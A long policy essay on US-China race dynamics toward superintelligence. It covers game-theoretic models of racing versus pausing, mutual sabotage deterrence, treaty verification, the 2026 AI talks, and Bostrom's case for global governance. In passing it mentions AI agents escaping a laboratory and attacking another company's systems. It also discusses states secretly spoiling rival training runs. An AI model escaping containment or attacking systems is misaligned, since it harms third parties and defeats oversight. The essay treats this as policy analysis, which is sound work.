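Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) are also reasons not to. If ASI would give its owner overwhelming power, a rival has good reason to attack before the system is finished. A race also leaves less time to learn how to control ASI, and a government that did control it might no longer need its citizens' consent. They conclude that the United States and China are in a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

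That conclusion holds only if a country that races alone does worse than it would under mutual restraint. Suppose that in the earlier two-country race, with risks of 5% and 8%, racing also adds a five-point risk of catastrophic war, whether one country races or both do.

| Risk 10% with one racer, 13% with two | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −19, −1 |
| A races | −1, −19 | −13, −13 |

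The extra danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, because a country that races alone now gets −1 instead of 4.5. But even if Katzke and Futerman are right about the game, each government would need to be about 86% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

Their argument also assumes that ASI would be decisive, which not everyone accepts. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against ASI, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead. If either view is right, a rival has less reason to attack, but states also have less to gain from racing.

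### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect a great power to try to stop a rival from building superintelligence. It would start by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks and finally missiles at the rival's data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If both countries know that a bid for dominance would fail, neither has much reason to make one.

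Deterrence of this kind doesn't require trust or a treaty, and the threat can be believable. In the original race with risks of 5% and 8%, a country that holds back while its rival races has an expected payoff of −14.5. If an attack were certain to stop the rival, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of starting a war with a payoff of −100 was below 14.5%. If the attack had only an even chance of working, the limit would be about 7%. But a government that reasoned this way might accept a 10% risk of nuclear war.

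Rendall and colleagues think that officials may regard superintelligence as science fiction and so be unwilling to fight a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. They would be more willing if AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, but by then there might be little time to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas a saboteur has to act earlier, based on a guess about what another country's laboratory is doing. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, every group crossed the danger line when the players didn't know where it was.

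A country that fears sabotage may also hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

### A ban until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans in the institute's own polling agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

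Supporters argue that an ASI nobody can control would be useless to whoever built it. A country that gives up building one therefore loses much less than it seems to, and everyone can have the benefits later if researchers work out how to control ASI.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping ASI from being built for 20 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published a draft agreement in 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Members would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors and stop research that could lead to ASI. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach the training limit, while 10,000 would take about three days.

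The American Enterprise Institute warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to an American ban but not to a treaty that binds both countries. The harder questions are whether each country would want to keep such a treaty and could tell if the other was cheating.

### When a pause would pay

Roussel and colleagues try to answer the question of self-interest with a four-variable model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either races, with a 15% chance of losing control of the ASI it builds, or pauses to make its ASI completely safe. In the model, one of them always builds ASI.

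| Variable | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Δ | The frontrunner's lead in capability |
| W | How much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all) |
| C | The cost of losing control |
| σ | How uncertain the outcome is |

Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both sides get −C. When W is 1 and C is 2, the drop from defeat to catastrophe is twice as large as the drop from victory to defeat.

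If both states pause or both race, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and a larger σ makes that lead matter less. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability. If the two are equally capable and σ is 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

Suppose the states are equal and W is 1. If the other pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) by racing, so pausing is better once C is above about 1.6. If the other races, pausing is better only once C is above about 8.9. More generally, let L be a state's chance of losing when both do the same, and let B be 0.15/σ. It does better to pause when

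C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1, if its rival pauses

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)L − 1, if its rival races

Roussel and colleagues use these limits to divide the possible rivalries into four worlds. In "preemption" both states race, and in "safe harmony" both pause. In "trust" they face a trust game. In "subversion" the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The table shows the values of C that lead to each world when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

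| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both do the same | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe harmony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | Below 2.9 | 2.9–3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0–3.7 | Above 3.7 |

As the cost C rises, equal rivals move from racing to a trust game and then to pausing. If one rival is far ahead, it becomes cautious first, while the other still has little to lose by gambling. Roussel and colleagues associate preemption with rivals who are nearly level, but in their formulas the range of C over which both race is widest when one has a modest lead.

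A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W falls to 0.7, the limits for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. With W back at 1, raising σ to 0.2 lowers the limits to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting safety then does less to improve a racer's chances. Somebody always builds ASI in the model, so σ measures how much luck decides who wins, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible.

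This also means that their "moratorium" differs from the one the October statement demands, because a state that pauses can still win, and can save everyone by finishing first with a safe system. Suppose instead that nobody builds ASI during a pause, that each state values this situation at 0.5, and that a lone racer is certain to succeed. Each state would then keep to a mutual pause if C were above 2.3. But it would never gain by pausing while its rival raced, however terrible the catastrophe, because its pause would leave the danger unchanged. Safe harmony would no longer be possible, and trust would be the best remaining case.

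In the RAND model that Tan cited, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2026), states earn returns on AI before anyone reaches AGI, and they have beliefs about what AGI will cost and when it will arrive. Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out both features. They credit the RAND model with combining the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game in one framework. In both models, mutual restraint is stable if the danger is great enough. But a state that earns money at every step gives up more by pausing than one that earns it only at the end.

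### Whether 15% is right, and who believes it

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. In an older survey, the average estimate was a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Given these numbers, 15% is a reasonable guess, but the surveys covered the risk from advanced AI in general. The model requires an estimate of how much danger racing adds compared with pausing, and Roussel and colleagues attribute all the danger to racing.

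Changing the 15% gives these results for equal rivals, with W and σ still at 1 and 0.1.

| Risk from racing | Both race | Trust game | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | C below 2.9 | 2.9–5.2 | Above 5.2 |
| 15% | C below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 30% | C below 0.6 | 0.6–21.3 | Above 21.3 |

A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but a unilateral pause harder. This result follows from Roussel and colleagues' assumption that a state that accepts twice the risk also gets twice the boost to its capability. If racing brought the same boost at every level of risk, a higher risk would favour pausing in both cases.

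The states must also believe in the danger. Roussel and colleagues think states increasingly do, and cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the first global AI safety summit that year, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. But Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues describe how, a few weeks later, his cost-cutters moved to dismiss most federal employees working on AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that by November 2026 Trump was calling the technology "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it and be careful. The trend is less steady than the model's hopeful conclusion requires.

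One optimistic country is enough to start this race, as in the earlier two-country race. If the United States thinks C is 1, China thinks it is 5, and the two are equally matched, both will race, because China would pause alone only if it thought C was at least 8.9.

### Is there a race?

Many Americans in politics and business say that their country is in a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but private companies, not a state laboratory, still lead the work. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", said in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". Yet his government has let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips under licence, which is hard to reconcile with a race for world domination.

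The evidence about China is thinner. Rendall and colleagues find that, at least in public, its government is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to reach ASI first. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips. A government in a desperate hurry would probably buy the best chips it could get, but one preparing for a long contest might prefer not to depend on its rival.

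Public behaviour is only a rough guide to what a government is doing, since the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme while denouncing such weapons. Alibaba's roadmap shows that some powerful people in China want superintelligence. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. On balance, companies in both countries are competing hard and the American government talks as if it were racing, but the Chinese government may or may not be racing.

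Talking about an AI race can help to start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, even if no race had begun. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, now concludes that the story that China is racing to build ASI is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of them work for technology companies, which can use the story to argue against regulation.

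A single speech could push a rival's confidence below the 35% needed for restraint in the earlier trust game. Suppose China is 45% confident that the United States is willing to hold back. It then hears a speech, perhaps meant only for American voters, that a government bent on racing would be twice as likely to give as one willing to hold back. China's confidence should fall to about 29%, so it races.

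On present evidence, American leaders have more to gain by finding out what China is doing than by claiming they already know. The claim that the two countries are racing to build superintelligence suits technology companies, but it could still be true, and a country that ignored a real race could lose it.

### What inspectors could see

Each government could check some parts of an agreement without the other's help, but other parts would need inspectors.

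| What the agreement limits | What inspectors could detect | What they might miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large data centres | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, visible from satellites | Many small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Chips | Production and sales at the few factories that make the best ones | Smuggled or rented chips, and secret production |
| Training runs | Logs, power use and saved copies of a model at different stages | Runs on undeclared chips |
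| Research | What staff tell interviewers, and what embedded evaluators notice | A better method that only a few people know |

A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts, so it is much easier to find than a biological laboratory. But satellite images don't show whether a company is training a forbidden model or serving its customers. To find out, inspectors would need access to the site or to reliable records. They could ask for snapshots of a model taken during training, choose some of the intervals between snapshots at random and repeat the calculations. If a company had falsified 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified interval.

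Those checks would apply only to chips that inspectors knew about. American investigators are already looking into possible smuggling, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips remotely, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. Export controls may slow China down, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip factories. The more chips it makes at home, the less outsiders can learn from foreign suppliers' sales records.

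Hidden progress in algorithms is the most serious gap in a treaty based on chips. If researchers cut the computing needed for the same performance to a third each year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what once took 27 times as much computing. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict the research itself, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. Rendall and colleagues expect ASI will eventually be possible on widely available hardware, which suggests that such a treaty would provide only temporary safety.

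A secret research project also has to keep its staff quiet. If each of 500 people had an independent 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 92%. With 20 people, it would be about 10%. Whistleblowers would face very different risks in Beijing and San Francisco, so the US government might not trust whistleblowing to expose secret projects equally well in both.

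Imperfect verification can be enough if a small violation brings little advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could keep pacing when a firm that cheated had only a short time to build a lead. A treaty would give inspectors years to notice cheating if it kept both countries far from ASI, but not if it let them come within a few weeks of it.

### The talks of 2026

The Biden administration and the Chinese government held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued that talking would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. That gives the United States a good reason to attend, but it also gives China a good reason to say little.

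American and Chinese officials held the first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term. Beijing said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

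An incident channel between the United States and China could be useful if an AI agent broke out of a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Without a quick explanation, the victim might take the accident for an act of war. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

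On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The new American chip rule came six days later, and China objected. Three days after that, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should guard against the risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It isn't clear whether officials also held the separate exchange they had planned for November.

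The most specific result from Shenzhen was an agreement between the presidents, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should never take major military action on its own. But VOA points out that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. The governments also haven't defined a major action or said how much human involvement is enough. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would be involved in the decision but might not have time to evaluate it.

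None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In Shenzhen Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

He may be right, but modest steps can make larger ones possible. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and first limited their long-range missiles nine years later, in 1972. An incident channel could also give each government some practice in judging whether the other tells the truth, which they would need before either relied on a pause. With AI, they may have less than nine years to learn this.

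Other contacts are growing. Military officials from both countries met twice in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, then said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their dispute over AI chips is still unresolved.

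## Bostrom's proposal for global government

The United States and China can each refuse an agreement on AI or leave one later, as the United States left the Paris Agreement and the ABM and INF treaties. That freedom would be much more dangerous if someone invented a technology that let one uncooperative country ruin all the others.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided the black ones through luck, not careful policy.

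Luckily, the fuel for an atomic bomb is hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have built one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government could close its physics departments to protect the secret, but the dismissed students would wonder why, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that somebody would eventually publish the answer. The government could also ban glass, but broken pieces would still lie everywhere. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

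Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. People and governments have a wide range of motives, with many following their own interests and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

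Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis covers much more than existential risk. He chose the lower threshold because people might accept drastic measures to prevent disasters of that size too.

### Malice, incentives and bad luck

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types.

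| Type | His example | What causes the disaster | Is it a coordination failure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | A few people who want destruction get the means | Not among those people, but it can be among governments that fail to stop them |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | A few powerful states have strong reasons to do something terrible | Yes |
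| 2b | Much worse global warming | Huge numbers of people each do a little harm for private gain | Yes |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Everyone misjudges the danger | No |

In the first-strike example, navies can easily track missile submarines and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond, so each side is afraid to wait. In the climate example, the planet is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than in reality and warms by 15–20°C.

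Type 0 can be hard to tell from Type 2a. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. An equally bad mistake about whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere could have killed everyone, and the disaster would have looked like plain bad luck.

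But suppose the physicists had calculated a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. Everyone would have been better off waiting, yet the Americans might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would. Bostrom classifies that case as Type 2a, along with a race to build superintelligent AI. He reserves Type 0 for cases in which well-coordinated decision-makers would have made the same mistake.

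### Policing people and governing states

Stopping all technological progress would prevent black balls, but Bostrom thinks it is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. He also doubts that making people kinder would help much against Type 1. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon. Suppose the number is equally likely to lie in each of five ranges, from 1–10 up to 10,000–100,000. If 8,000 people are willing, halving that number prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000, a chance of about 6%.

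That leaves two remedies. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send everything to AI systems, which alert a human officer if they detect suspicious activity. The officer can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

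Preventive policing would deal with most Type 1 dangers if every country adopted it. It would do little about Type 2a dangers, which come from governments, and might make them worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars have depended on states with great power over their own people.

The second remedy is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when doing so goes against their vital interests. This is Hardin's mutual coercion applied to governments. Such an authority could order every country to scrap its nuclear weapons, and enforce the order by sending inspectors wherever they needed to go or by keeping its own arsenal to deter cheating. It could also force countries to cut emissions or police their laboratories. It would help little with Type 0, because it could make the same mistake as everyone else.

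The "global governance" Bostrom writes of could come from strong international institutions or from a superpower dominant enough to impose emergency rules on everyone else. He doesn't insist on a world government with its own parliament and taxes. The authority would need to control only dangers that could devastate civilisation.

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The more likely it is to be true, the stronger the case for both remedies. But he does not say whether they would do more good than harm overall, so he endorses less than his critics sometimes suppose.

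His conclusion also follows partly from his definitions. He defines a vulnerable world as one that faces devastation unless it leaves the semi-anarchic condition, so any lasting solution has to change that condition. Whether the urn contains a black ball is a factual question, and he offers imagined examples instead of an estimate.

### Alexander's Moloch

A civilisation might also lose what it values without drawing a black ball. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If every farm uses a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700. An owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses $1, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. They copy him, and the lake fills with waste again.

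Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, takes Moloch's name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who took it from an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. Moloch stands for a system that everyone hates and nobody controls. Alexander argues more broadly that whenever competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, some will do it and the rest must follow or fail. Once they have all done it, they have lost what they gave up without gaining an advantage over each other. In the long run, competition would strip away leisure, art, kindness and anything else that doesn't help people win. Under Bostrom's definition, that could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

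Alexander lists four things that have held this process back. A society with spare resources can use some of them for luxuries. Human bodies have limits, so even a slave owner has to let his workers eat and sleep. Companies have to please customers, and politicians have to please voters. People also coordinate through governments, laws and customs. He thinks technology is weakening the first three, since machines, for example, don't need sleep. Better communication may strengthen the fourth, but only while the people who coordinate have most of the force on their side.

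A dictator could end competition within one country, but the country might then lose to foreign rivals that had sacrificed more to compete. Alexander therefore hopes for a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition everywhere. Such an AI would be a world government without people in charge, and a mistake in its values might be impossible to correct.

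Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when making them 95% selfish would be enough to change the result. It would not be enough in the fish farming example. If a farmer values a dollar for another farmer at 5 cents, his filter is worth about $51 a month to him, far less than the $300 it costs. He would have to value that dollar at about 30 cents for the filter to be worth buying. But people also keep promises and punish cheats, as the volunteers in Ostrom's experiments did, and those habits can achieve more than slight generosity does. Most real competition is also mild enough for firms to survive an occasional unselfish decision.

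Some of Alexander's traps don't need an authority to end them. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. Everybody hates the rules but obeys them out of fear of the others. This works like a trust game. If all the citizens believed that the rest would stop tomorrow, they could stop too and would have no reason to start again. The fish farmers, by contrast, would start polluting again, so they need something to enforce a pact.

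### A tyranny with no outside

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) sees world government itself as a possible catastrophe. Totalitarian states have often softened or collapsed when power passed to leaders who no longer believed in the system. Caplan, an economist, thinks free countries help to bring this about. In an Econlib post (2005), he argues that a totalitarian state must either let its future leaders see the outside world, which undermines their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face this choice because it would have no rivals.

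Econlib (2008) quotes his guess that there is a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. In the same chapter, he raises the chance to 25% if the number of countries falls to one and lowers it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall at all. He fears that turning to world government to prevent catastrophes could lead to a worse one.

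The legal scholar Ilya Somin also argues, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, that people under a world government could no longer escape bad rule by moving abroad. At The Volokh Conspiracy, he puts the chance that a world government would turn into global totalitarianism within a century or two at "far less than 50%", which he still considers alarming.

Supporters can answer that the present system could also lead to tyranny, because the winner of a race for superintelligence might rule everyone without their consent. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complains that people who study catastrophes dwell on the risks of government and forget the risks of anarchy. *Singleton*, an online essay, predicts that a single world government would reduce most of the large existential risks, but counts a stable world tyranny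 as one of them.

Bostrom's answer is to build safeguards into the system. Several independent bodies could each have to approve any use of the surveillance, and officials could see only the information they needed. If there are five bodies, and a would-be tyrant has an independent 10% chance of controlling each one, the chance that he controls all five is one in 100,000. But if each body also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, the system fails to act in about 23% of emergencies. A tyrant who already controls the police may also find it easy to take over all five bodies at once.

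Bostrom thinks governments might have to build the surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby, because the recipe for a terrible weapon could spread within hours. He admits this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". A careful project begun in calm times might still be less dangerous than one rushed through by frightened governments after a few cities had been destroyed.

Surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarianism turns some of its victims against humanity. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. This is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how common it is. By the earlier arithmetic, even doubling the number of would-be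 destroyers would change the outcome in only about 6% of cases.

An honest world authority could still make mistakes, and there would be no other government to show that a different policy works better. Canadians, by contrast, could compare their cod policy with Norway's. If each government has a 10% chance of adopting a disastrous policy, ten independent governments would almost never all adopt it, so most people would escape and the rest could learn from them. A single government would have a 10% chance of imposing it on everyone. But if one country's mistake is enough to kill everyone, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% with one government to 65% with ten.

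### Getting there

States that could agree to obey a world authority might not need one, because they could keep ordinary treaties. The Baruch Plan would have created an authority over only one technology, but the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on who should take the first risk.

States have occasionally got round this problem. In the 1780s the American Congress could ask the states for money but couldn't make them pay, and changing the rules required all 13 to agree. The 1787 constitution, however, would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. Rhode Island held out until 1790 and joined soon after the Senate voted to cut off its trade. Joining once can be easier than cooperating every year, since a state needs to be willing only when it joins. But unlike the states that a global government would have to unite, the American states had recently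 fought a war on the same side, and none of them had nuclear weapons.

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that Alexander Wendt, an influential scholar of international relations, considers a world government "inevitable". Even if he is right, it could arrive too late. Bostrom warns against waiting until a danger is obvious. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear weapons might destroy them, yet decades of talks achieved only limited disarmament.

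A dominant superpower could impose an authority faster, without anyone's agreement. But an attempt to become that dominant, like a bid for superintelligence, could provoke the kind of race or attack that the authority is supposed to prevent.

### What the choice depends on

Suppose the world faces a risk p of existential catastrophe, and a world authority would remove a share r of it. The authority would also add t to the chance of a lasting tyranny, which is k times as bad as extinction. Leaving aside its other effects, the world is better off with the authority if

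rp > kt

Caplan guesses 25% with one country and 0.1% with as many countries as now, so t is about 25 percentage points over a thousand years. If Ord's one in six for the coming century were all the existential risk in the next thousand years, p would be 17%. If the risk were one in six in every century, p would be 84%. The table shows how much of the risk the authority would have to remove.

| Existential risk over 1,000 years | Tyranny is as bad as extinction | Tyranny is half as bad |
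| --- | --- | --- |
| 17% | More than all of it | 75% |
| 84% | 30% | 15% |

Two people who accept the same guesses about tyranny can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how dangerous later centuries will be. Ord's figure also includes disasters that no authority could prevent, which makes a high r harder to reach.

Trying to create the authority also carries risks. Suppose the authority would reduce the combined danger by 5 percentage points, but an attempt to set it up has only a one in ten chance of success. The attempt would then reduce the danger by 0.5 percentage points on average, so even a 1% chance of it starting a war fatal to humanity would add more risk than the attempt removed.

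There has never been a world government from which to estimate r or t, and k is a moral judgement. The formula also compares a world authority with doing nothing, although governments could try less drastic measures first. If those measures removed most of the risk, the authority would have less risk left to remove, but the danger of tyranny would be just as great.

### Narrower alternatives

Governments can set up an agency for one technology without giving it power over anything else. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, sends inspectors to its member states. By July 2023, those states had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, kept part of its arsenal secret and used chemical weapons again. An agency like this can catch most cheating and still not be enough to protect against a weapon that could kill everyone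 in a single use.

Bostrom suggests starting with particular fields. For instance, a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. He warns that such measures protect against only some dangers, perhaps for a limited time. They also require somebody to guess which technology will be dangerous. Ćirković proposes mapping future technologies and the links between them, so that researchers can identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls black balls, and avoid developing them. A detailed map could help governments, but it would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

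Others would spread power among many bodies. *A World of Views* (2014) dismisses a world government as "just another control layer" on hierarchies that already cope badly with rapid change. *Living Cognitive Society* (2016) prefers a distributed process in which institutions at every scale form, adapt and dissolve, with nobody in overall charge. This resembles Ostrom's polycentric approach and would give a tyrant no single office to capture. In arguing for distributed governance, neither paper explains how it would stop a determined state from building a forbidden weapon.

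Having several authorities adds protection only if they check the same things. If three authorities independently screen every DNA order and each catches 80% of the dangerous ones, fewer than 1% of dangerous orders get past all three. If each screens only the orders in its own region, a buyer who tries all three has a 49% chance of getting at least one dangerous order through. Bostrom notes that biosecurity rules are closer to the second arrangement, since countries set their own and a criminal can look for the laxest.

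Governments can also speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. He would put more money into detecting outbreaks and filtering air, and none into enriching uranium with lasers, a technique that could make bombs easier to build. If a new technology carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each month until a defence exists, the total risk over a two-year wait is 21%. If the defence arrives a year earlier, the total falls to 11%.

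A country can do much of this alone, without a treaty or new powers over its citizens, but it may still be tempted to free-ride. There may never be a good defence against some weapons, such as large nuclear arsenals.
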